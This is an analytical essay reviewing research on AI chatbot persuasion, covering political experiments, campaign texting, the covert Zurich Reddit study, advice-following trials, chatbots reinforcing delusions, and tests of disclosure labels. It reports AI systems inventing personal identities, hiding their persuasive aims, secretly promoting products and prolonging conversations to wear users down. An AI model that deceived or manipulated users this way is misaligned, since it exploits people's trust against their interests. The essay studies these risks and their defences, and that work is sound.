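Emotional appeals look weaker when the aim is to change a political opinion. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of persuasion instructions. None was purely emotional, but telling the model to present facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use personal experiences and compelling stories. Chen and colleagues got mixed results from the same fact-heavy instruction, but emotional style has no comparable record of success. In the Harborview experiment, a warm manner made the assistant less persuasive.

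The petition experiments give a different picture of emotion because they measured what people did as well as what they thought. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including one that aimed to stir people's emotions and one that got them to think about how they would regret doing nothing. Giving people facts about the issue did well at raising support but produced the fewest signatures, increasing the signing rate by only 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the strategies increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and building up from small commitments (20.6).

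The two emotional strategies therefore fell between 16.2 and 20.6 points, and a practical plan did at least as well. All eight strategies increased signatures, some with no detectable effect on what people thought of the petition. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mostly among people who didn't.

This matters for the loan because, if the woman already wants a flat of her own, an assistant doesn't need to change her beliefs about it. An appeal to her feelings might be enough to get her to apply. However, signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address, and it may be harder to get money from people. Wei and colleagues cite two studies of charity chatbots in which researchers varied the chatbot's emotional language or the personality its wording conveyed. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had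 no consistent effect on donations.

I think emotional appeals are better at keeping people in a conversation than at changing their beliefs, with their effect on choices somewhere in between. The evidence that they prolong conversations is the strongest, because De Freitas and colleagues changed one reply and recorded what people did next. The petition results show that emotional appeals can influence choices about as well as other methods, but not that they work better. The best evidence that they change beliefs comes from a study of 24 people in which the chatbot also became more assertive.

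Delaying someone's goodbye might make a chatbot more persuasive by giving it time to make more claims. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI made between five and six fact-checkable claims per exchange, so if a hint about "one more thing" kept someone for three more exchanges, the chatbot could fit in more than 15 extra claims. This is only an inference, because someone who stays out of curiosity may not listen to an argument about anything else, and someone who stays to complain almost certainly won't. Researchers could test it by having a chatbot argue for a policy and, when the person says goodbye, either let them go or use the hint and carry on arguing. They would then compare everyone's views, including those of the people who left.

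## Checking the laboratory results against life outside

In paid text conversations, AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. If it were as influential elsewhere, the effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli looked for them in the 2026 American midterm elections and in foreign propaganda, and found almost none. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to AI's apparently small effect on the world than to the experiments. Simon expects these systems to be limited for the foreseeable future by how hard it is to get people's attention.

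Sceptics argue that experiments make persuasion easy. Researchers pay people to listen, whereas a doorstep canvasser has to get someone's attention before making an argument. Participants also usually hear only one side, and Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for these studies don't hold their views very strongly.

The claim about weak views is the least secure. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. People don't usually give up such beliefs easily. But these participants had also agreed to talk to the model, so the result doesn't weaken the point about attention.

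### Few voters reply to a campaign's chatbot

Tadepalli's most striking figure comes from a campaign that used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. The campaign supplied the figure, which Tadepalli credits to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026). Two other figures also come from people who run or sell such chatbots. One is in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), and the other is in Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026).

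| Who supplied the figure | Share of voters who replied |
|---|---|
| The campaign Tadepalli cites | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, which texted undecided voters in Wisconsin | About 0.9% (just over 10,000 of 1.1 million) |
| Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting | 5% to 10% |

Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Vector Political gave Javaid the same percentages, but for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which can take five minutes. The two figures may describe different campaigns, but the claim of an hour or more needs checking before anyone relies on it.

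These reply rates are so low that even a very persuasive chatbot would change very few votes in an election. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply, and 255 of those have a proper conversation. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot conversation raised the share of people taking its side by at most about 20 percentage points. If the campaign's chatbot did as well, it would win over about 51 people, or 0.05% of those texted. Even if it did as well with everyone who replied, it would win over only 340.

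So the campaign figures are good evidence that chatbots struggle to start conversations, but almost no evidence of what happens after one starts. To learn that, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters to text, then survey both the voters it texted and those it didn't. The candidate Defend Our Courts supported won easily, but that doesn't show that its chatbot helped.

The need to reach people also keeps costs up. Simon quotes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but campaigns would still spend most of the money on getting people's attention.

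Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But voters don't converse with an advert, even one made with AI. Any effect the adverts had before the final polls would already have shown up in those polls, and polls miss for many other reasons. The Social Science Research Council lists Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as 2024 presidential candidates who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. All three lost, but they were long shots anyway.

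Covert propaganda operations have also had trouble reaching an audience. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report dates from 2024, so it covers older models, and it can only include operations that OpenAI caught.

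### People who ask for advice

An assistant already has its user's attention, and some voters now ask one for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to keep Spencer Pratt from winning. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. A campaign's reply rate would not include that conversation, but nobody can say how Taylor would have voted without it.

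The sceptics can still reply, with good reason, that an assistant has only part of a person's attention. The woman's assistant competes with her sister, her partner, her bank balance and other lenders' websites. This competition may be one reason why most of AI's effect on opinions fades within months. Some people also stop using chatbots altogether. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI. About a year later, 439 of them responded to a follow-up, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots.

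However, the same study suggests that the competition can weaken. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the study only observed users, so people who were already losing touch with friends may have turned to AI companions more. Also, only 37% of participants returned for the second survey.

The sceptics' reply is therefore most convincing for settled opinions held by people with a normal social life. It is less convincing for people who are isolated, or for quick decisions made late at night, when only the assistant is available to give advice.

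### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

One experiment tested AI on people who were not paid to take part, although they had asked to hear opposing views. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters credit comments that change their minds.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For some replies, a language model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their history. Other replies used no profile, and a third set came from a model trained on comments that had earned credit. For each post, the system produced sixteen candidate replies, had a model compare them, and posted the winner after a random delay.

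Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the draft paper, which is no longer public, found the comments three to six times as persuasive as people's by the forum's own measure. Linch places them at about the 98th percentile of users. In the draft, replies based on a profile earned credit 18% of the time, replies without one 17%, and replies by people about 3%. The profiles therefore made little or no detectable difference, much as in the experiments on political opinions.

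The comparison with people favors the AI, because each AI comment was chosen over fifteen others and typically ran to more than 200 words, while anyone can post a quick remark on the forum. The credit also records only that someone was willing to acknowledge a change of mind in public that day, and nobody measured whether the change lasted.

The AI comments also contained false claims about who had written them. In 43% of the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. The false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some posters may have been persuaded by the supposed experience rather than the argument. Linch thinks the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate ends will also lie. That is a fair point about fraud and propaganda,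 but the results are a poor guide to how persuasive an assistant could be when its user knows it is software, because it can't credibly claim to have survived an assault.

The researchers did not ask the forum's users or moderators for permission, and the forum's rules prohibited AI-written comments. They told the moderators only after the study had ended. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports their defence that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers' university formally warned the lead researcher but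 described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication.

Checking each comment was a poor substitute for consent, since an invented account of rape passed the check. It also couldn't protect the forum, whose users now have reason to doubt that they are arguing with a real person.

### Whether people act on a chatbot's advice

The best evidence about private decisions comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. For half of those seeking advice, GPT-4o also had their demographic details, questionnaire answers and what they had written about the problem. About 95% of participants came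 back two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice about their hobbies, so the first figure alone overstates the chatbot's influence. The difference is about 16 percentage points, with an error range of 10 to 22.

Even the gap doesn't measure persuasion. Someone told by the chatbot to speak to their manager may already have been planning to, and the study had no group that thought over the same kind of problem without a chatbot. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests they weren't only doing what they already intended. But the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was. They also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and some people may have said they followed the advice to please the researchers.

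More worryingly, over 60% of people followed advice that a model had rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% did so. Luettgau and colleagues had told everyone that the advice came from AI and to treat it with caution.

Personal information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that personal details matter more when people are deciding about their own lives than when they are judging government policy. In the DeepMind trial, by contrast, Akbulut and colleagues found that people with personalised chatbots were at first less inclined to follow the advice. The results may differ because GPT-4o had details of the specific problem being discussed.

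Discussing their problems with GPT-4o didn't leave people better off. Straight afterwards, they felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps the people who acted on advice were already in a better position to improve their lives.

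The advice seems to have been mostly harmless. Without the researchers' filter for harmful messages, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. A company that earned a fee from the advice might give harmful advice much more often. The trial shows that people report acting on a chatbot's suggestions after a single conversation, which is the part of the loan case that the sceptics' evidence leaves open. It can't show how many people would follow advice against their interests.

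### Lawsuits and clinical reports

The most serious allegations concern people who used chatbots for weeks or months, often while unwell. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

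In an earlier British case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on Replika, and when he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The court also heard that he was psychotic and had sought jobs that would bring him close to the royal family.

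Doctors have described chatbots reinforcing delusions in a similar way. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chat logs show that it encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but became ill again three months later, after she had stopped it, restarted the stimulants and continued using chatbots heavily.

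A complete log of such a case shows what the chatbot wrote and whether a belief appeared first in its messages or in the user's. One authentic log is enough to prove that a model can reinforce a delusion despite its safety training. This kind of affirmation isn't confined to isolated cases. Stanford University (2026), summarising research by Cheng and colleagues, says that chatbots affirmed users' behaviour even when it was harmful or illegal.

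A chat log can't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Chail might have gone to Windsor anyway. In the clinical case, sleep loss, stimulants and heavy chatbot use occurred together, so no one can tell how much each contributed. Her relapse might have helped to separate their effects if resuming chatbot use had been the only change, but her medication had changed too. A verdict wouldn't settle the scientific question, because a court decides whether a company is legally responsible for one person's harm, and a settlement leaves even that undecided.

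Individual cases are an even worse guide to how often this happens. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6% to 8% of people in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety two to three weeks later. Roughly 140 to 180 people could therefore truthfully say that their mental health had declined after a conversation with a chatbot. But there is no sign that the advice was to blame, because the rates were so similar in every group.

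But a trial of this size can easily miss a rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, there would be about a 79% chance that none of 2,302 participants would be harmed. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 people. Luettgau and colleagues also studied only a single short conversation with members of the general public, so their reassuring result doesn't extend to a vulnerable person who talks to a chatbot every night.

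Providers can at least count the conversations that look dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million people. That estimate includes people who would have been ill anyway and possibly some whom ChatGPT helped, so the number of people it made worse could be far lower.

### The records that outsiders lack

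Anyone judging whether an assistant had talked its users into something would need several kinds of record, and no one organisation is likely to hold them all.

| What the assessor wants to know | Record needed | Why it is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| What influenced this user | Every message, with the stored notes the model received and the version of the model | Users can usually export their messages but not everything the model read |
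| Whether the user already held the view | Dated conversations from before the advice | The user may have deleted them, or have expressed the view only to friends |
| Whether the user would have acted anyway | Results from randomly giving some users a different version of the assistant | Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep such tests private |
| How common the problem is | Counts from all users, with the definitions used | Complaints and lawsuits include only people who noticed harm |
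| What happened afterwards | Purchases, debts or medical outcomes | The provider often doesn't know, and another company or a hospital does |

Privacy is a legitimate reason for withholding much of this. The log that shows how an assistant influenced the woman also contains details of her debts, her insomnia and her partner, who never agreed to any of it. Campaigns and companies also have less respectable reasons. A partner at Vector Political told Javaid that campaigns using its chatbots don't want to share their "secret sauce". A company that studies whether its assistant harms people may also produce evidence for future lawsuits against it.

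The Reddit experiment shows that publishing the text of the comments isn't enough to let outsiders check the results. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, while the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed contains 1,532. The archive doesn't show which model wrote each comment or whether it used a profile of the poster, so an outsider can count the false identities but can't check whether the personalised replies worked better.

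Independent researchers could work inside a provider's systems and take out only totals, which would protect most users' privacy. In the loan case, the company may already have nearly everything the researchers would need. It could turn memory off for a random group of consenting users, and it would know how many people in each group borrowed because the lender pays it a fee for every loan.

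## Whether people can resist on their own

Until providers run such trials and publish them, the woman's main protection is her own judgement. She could ignore everything the assistant suggests, but then she would also ignore its advice to compare lenders or to think again in daylight. Resisting well means accepting good reasons and rejecting bad ones, so a test of resistance has to include both:

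**selectivity = share persuaded when the adviser is right − share persuaded when the adviser is wrong**

Someone who believes everything scores 0 on this measure, and so does someone who believes nothing.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI argued for right and wrong answers to reasoning questions. By a rough calculation from the first and last conversations, it persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a selectivity of only 10 points. The instructions had warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, selectivity was 32 points with human advisers and 15 with GPT-5, though that difference could be due to chance.

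Making people more suspicious can also make them reject good reasons. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT. It was instructed to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Some people first saw a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other party. These people ended up further from the economists' view. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 among people who saw no warning.

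### When the persuader's reasons are true

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that a capable persuader may not need manipulative tricks that an alert person could learn to spot. The easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. If that action also benefits the persuader, both sides gain.

Binder gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful in the US Senate partly by finding trades among its 203 committee seats. The trades gave senators the seats they wanted, so they owed him, even many who disliked him. An AI that knew the circumstances of millions of people could find far more such deals. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become.

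Suppose the woman pays 30% interest on her credit cards, and the assistant suggests paying them off with a loan at 20%. Every reason it gives could be true, and its owner would still earn a fee. She would find no tricks if she looked for them, and if this were the best loan available, she should probably take it. But another lender might charge 12%. She has to ask what the assistant left out, because checking what it said wouldn't reveal the cheaper loan.

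Binder also points out that a person who refuses a good deal is the only one who loses out by refusing, while everyone else keeps accepting. Individual caution won't stop one company's AI from gaining too much power. Competing AIs, or one that negotiates on the user's behalf, might limit what any single AI gains, though Binder doubts that the competing AIs would stay evenly matched.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits some of the evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories. A chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned rebuttals reduced belief by about 7 points less than the ordinary version. Stafford likewise argues in *Language models are persuasive* that facts matter more than the "grab-bag" of tricks from psychology.

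In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery in the AI's first message was the only opening tactic associated with success, although nobody has tested whether it was the cause. Other tactics are hard to spot, even for trained readers. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, they agreed less about which contained misleading statements than about any other feature, and a user reading quickly is unlikely to do better.

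### What has to happen in a person's mind

Psychologists have three well-known accounts of how people resist persuasion, all of which they developed before chatbots like these existed.

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the theory of persuasion knowledge in 1994. A person first has to notice that someone is trying to persuade them, then connect what they are hearing with that purpose, which changes what the message means to them. For example, a car buyer may enjoy a compliment until she realizes that the salesman gives the same one to everyone.

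An assistant gives its user few reasons to make that connection, because most of the time it is helping. People may also assume that artificial agents have no goals of their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, which covers studies with 1,668 people, argues that people make this assumption and so pay attention to how these agents do things rather than why. Stanford (2025) describes related work by Tormala and Lu, who found people more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. The participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. The woman may be right that the model has no wish to sell her a loan and still be wrong about the service, because the company that runs it wants to sell her one.

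Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that when people sense a threat to a freedom they thought they had, they become motivated to restore it. They get annoyed, think of objections, and may want the forbidden option more than before. The woman would react this way only if she felt pushed.

A pleasant conversation gives a user little to resist. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview with a researcher about an experiment with GPT-4, reports that the model agreed with people more often than human persuaders did and exchanged more pleasantries. It also offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands. Privacy may weaken reactance too, because nobody else sees the user back down. But clumsy pressure can still provoke people. In the experiments on companion apps, needy and restraining replies to a goodbye made people much keener to quit.

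William McGuire's inoculation theory, from the early 1960s, is about preparing people to resist persuasion. McGuire studied beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing their teeth after every meal. People who first read weak attacks on such a belief, along with answers to them, better resisted a stronger attack than people who had read only arguments for the belief. The weak attack shows people that the belief is vulnerable and gives them practice in defending it.

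This is hard to arrange for a private conversation. Opponents and journalists can answer a public advert, but nobody else sees what the assistant writes to the woman, so nobody can prepare her for it. She may have least practice in questioning her belief that the assistant is on her side. Ordinary use may not give her that practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that a month of discussing false news stories with an AI corrected people's beliefs but built no lasting skill at telling true stories from false ones.

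### Whether people argue less with an AI

All three theories give some role to counterarguing, or coming up with objections. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, on whether people counterargue less when they think they are talking with an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. In both groups, a language model wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's view.

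People who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino and Jung suggest that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with software. People who don't argue also miss the chance to remind themselves why they hold their view.

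The researchers tested this explanation in three ways. When they told people that the AI could change its mind, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when they asked people to try to persuade their partner. When people received a message they couldn't answer, the AI label gave no advantage. These results are good evidence that arguing back matters, though Tomaino doesn't give the effect sizes.

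Two other teams ran similar tests and got different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against beliefs that 955 people held, introducing it as either an AI or an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) ran the test with 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Confidence fell by 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label.

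| | Tomaino | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Matters of opinion | Conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Supposed human partner | Another participant | An expert | A student, a journalist or a trainee social worker |
| More persuasive label | AI | Neither | Human |
| Less arguing with the AI label | Yes | No clear difference | No clear difference |

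The difference in topic may explain part of the disagreement. No fact settles when someone should exercise, so the outcome may depend heavily on whether people bother to defend their preference. A conspiracy theory makes claims that evidence can contradict, and that evidence is the same whoever seems to supply it. Ballot and colleagues add that people may be warier of AI when their health is involved, and that attitudes to AI may have become more negative since the earlier study. Their participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom than the supposed human, the reverse of what Tormala and Lu's work would suggest.

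The human partner's role may also matter. Another participant seems open to persuasion, but an expert may seem nearly as unlikely to change their mind as an AI, which would remove the difference that Tomaino and Jung rely on. No experiment has varied both the subject and the role, so these explanations remain guesses.

Some participants also didn't believe the label. Among those whom Boissin and colleagues told they were talking with an expert, 21% suspected an AI, though excluding them didn't change the result. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group under the human label. The debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues only weakly supports Tomaino's side. People who believed they had debated an AI agreed more with their opponent, but FBK Magazine notes that they may have decided the opponent was an AI because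 they had changed their minds.

The loan raises questions of both preference and fact. The woman might argue less with an assistant than with her sister about whether she wants to live alone, but the label may make little difference to the factual question of whether the loan costs £4,770.

### What someone can do in the conversation

Knowing the subject seems to help people resist an AI that is wrong more than one that is right. Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer but were only 50% confident in it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with the wrong answer, confidence made less difference to whether a correct AI could persuade them (83% and 77%). But the researchers measured confidence instead of teaching anyone the subject, and even very confident people were often persuaded.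 In the third experiment, the AI's last task was to argue against the correct answer that each student felt surest of. The students were 95% confident on average, yet the AI talked 42% of them out of it. A bare statement that the other answer was correct persuaded only 17%.

Arguing back has a more mixed record. It seems to reduce persuasion whether or not the persuader is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had seen the bias warning held on to their misconceptions by writing and arguing more. But *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own side of a political issue against an AI still softened their position. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answer to a business problem, and the harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its answer.

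Challenging an AI sometimes exposes a bad argument, but users probably can't count on it to back down when it is wrong. When Jones and colleagues had an AI defend a false answer, it conceded in 11.0% of conversations with people who disagreed from the start, compared with 2.6% with people who agreed. It almost never gave up a true answer. Nearly half of the concessions on false answers came from one puzzle about sourdough, where the false answer was hard to defend consistently. GPT-5, the newer model in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had also dropped the puzzles that caused the most trouble.

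Discussion may still help people judge a claim. In one part of the third experiment, students never learned the right answers. During the first four questions, when the AI discussed its answer with students who disagreed, it persuaded 81% of them when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With one-line hints instead, the figures were 25% and 32%, so the students showed no sign of telling good hints from bad. They felt sure of their answers to these questions, and the pattern may not hold for subjects they know little about.

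The woman could also ask the assistant for the case against the loan. If an AI's arguments can shift the views of people who are defending their own side, then arguments against the loan should make her somewhat less inclined to borrow. This is an inference, and it depends on the assistant arguing honestly. The shopping chatbots that secretly promoted certain books described rival books blandly, and an assistant secretly promoting the loan could make a weak case against it. She would be safer asking a different company's assistant, without mentioning the first one's recommendation.

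Asking for shorter answers may not make a model much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be brief halved the word count and reduced the claims from about 26 to 18 without detectably weakening the effect. But the AI did lose its lead over expert debaters when researchers slowed and shortened its replies. The 18 claims in the brief answers may still have been enough to persuade people, or volume may matter less when someone's belief is false and a few good facts can undermine it.

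### Waiting, asking someone else and leaving

There is a good case for postponing a decision, because it gives the persuasion, and the mood it relied on, time to wear off. Most of an AI's effect on opinions fades within months, but researchers measured that fading after a month or more, so their results don't show how much one night would help. A night's wait would at least let the woman decide about the loan after some sleep, though waiting works only if she doesn't keep discussing the loan with the same assistant.

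Consulting someone else can make a person easier or harder to persuade. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had each participant talk with two AI agents, one that tried to persuade and one that played a fellow listener. Participants' attitudes changed more when the fellow listener gave in than when it held out, and they became more accepting at the moment it gave in. The sister may therefore help just by remaining unconvinced, even if she can't match the assistant's arguments. But a friend who has already been persuaded by the same assistant could add to its influence, and so could a second chatbot that a company had designed to agree with the first.

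The effect of the listener who held out wasn't selective either, since one who rejected good advice would presumably hold people back too. The sister can add information, because she knows how the quarrels look from outside and may have borrowed money herself. MIT Sloan similarly advises companies to check an AI's output outside the chat instead of asking the AI to defend it.

Ending the conversation is the simplest defence against being worn down. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems have "unlimited social stamina", so a user can't outlast them as she might a tired salesman. But she may leave too late. Conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted only 1.2 minutes on average, and the AI still won 79% of the final ones. Across the experiments, longer conversations weren't reliably more persuasive, and in one they were slightly less so. People chose when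 to stop, and those who resisted may have kept talking, so this doesn't show that staying is harmless. It does suggest that leaving after ten minutes offers little protection against an argument that worked in the first minute, so the best time to leave is before agreeing to anything.

### People who feel immune

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to expect persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves. The evidence on AI suggests that people can partly judge their own resistance to persuasion, but not well enough to rely on that judgment.

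Jones and colleagues gave students a questionnaire about how susceptible they were to persuasion in general. Students who scored one standard deviation lower were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded, so an AI that persuaded 70% of average students would still persuade about 66% of those who scored one standard deviation below average. Need for cognition (a taste for effortful thinking) mattered most, and students with more of it were harder to persuade. The students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so whether they had just been persuaded may have affected their answers.

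Noticing that an adviser is unreliable doesn't guarantee resistance either. In the second experiment, where nobody learned the right answers, students rated from 1 to 7 how often their adviser had been wrong. They gave the adviser that was always wrong a 4.0 and the one that was always right a 3.0, so they had noticed some difference. Yet the two persuaded nearly the same share of students on the final question, 89% and 90%.

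None of this directly tests people who believe that AI can't influence them. The questionnaire covered general habits, and someone might admit to being easily swayed by salespeople but feel safe with a chatbot. To test that belief, researchers could ask people how much they expect a chatbot to change their views, then randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or an active control. If the persuasive conversation changed the views of people who had predicted no change about as much as everyone else's, then feeling immune wouldn't protect people.

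## Testing protections: disclosure, warning tools, limits on the model and law

People who feel immune to a chatbot are unlikely to look for protection from it. Most of the protection will therefore have to come from the company that runs the chatbot, from a separate warning tool or from the law. Researchers can test nearly all of these with the same kind of experiment. They keep the chatbot, its instructions and the subject the same for everyone, randomly give some people the protection, and compare how far each group moves:

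**share of the effect removed = 1 − (effect with the protection ÷ effect without it)**

If a chatbot shifts people's views by 12 points without a warning and 9 points with one, the warning removes a quarter of the effect. The chatbot must have no information about who saw the warning, or it might adapt its arguments.

A high score isn't enough to recommend a protection, because a warning that made people ignore everything a chatbot wrote would remove the whole effect along with the benefit of any good advice. So the experiment needs a second half, in which the assistant gives honest, useful advice and researchers measure how much of it people still accept. It should also run for weeks, because people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a protection that halves a 12-point effect would take about 175 people per group, and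 detecting a 3-point drop in how far people follow good advice would take about 700.

### A label for the AI and a label for its purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the clearest test of disclosure. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies over two to six exchanges. The researchers gave the chatbot instructions from the *Levers* experiments that told it to use many facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They showed the disclosures on the survey website, so the chatbot had no information about which one a person had seen.

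| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label was hard to miss, because people had to spend at least ten seconds on a page that carried it and a banner repeated it throughout the conversation. Afterwards, 97.8% remembered it.

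The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked with an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

The fuller disclosure explained that the chatbot had instructions to change people's opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the one to keep its goal secret. People who read this were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, as persuasion knowledge theory predicts. They looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they didn't cut the conversation short, sending 3.4 messages on average compared with 3.0 in the unlabelled group.

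Even so, half of the shift remained, with people moving 6.3 points towards the view they had just read the chatbot was meant to promote. Knowing a speaker's purpose gives people a reason to doubt the speaker's claims, but it doesn't tell them the facts that the speaker left out.

The experiment had no group that chatted about something unrelated, so "half" is approximate. If people would have moved 1 point after an unrelated chat, the disclosure removed 54% of the effect instead of 50%. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist, and reported less change than they felt. A follow-up survey some weeks later would help settle whether they did.

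The researchers also estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, which included both Labour-leaning and Conservative-leaning ones. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to disclose its purpose too, and might lose a similar share of its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison's bias warning similarly made people less willing to accept an accurate correction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

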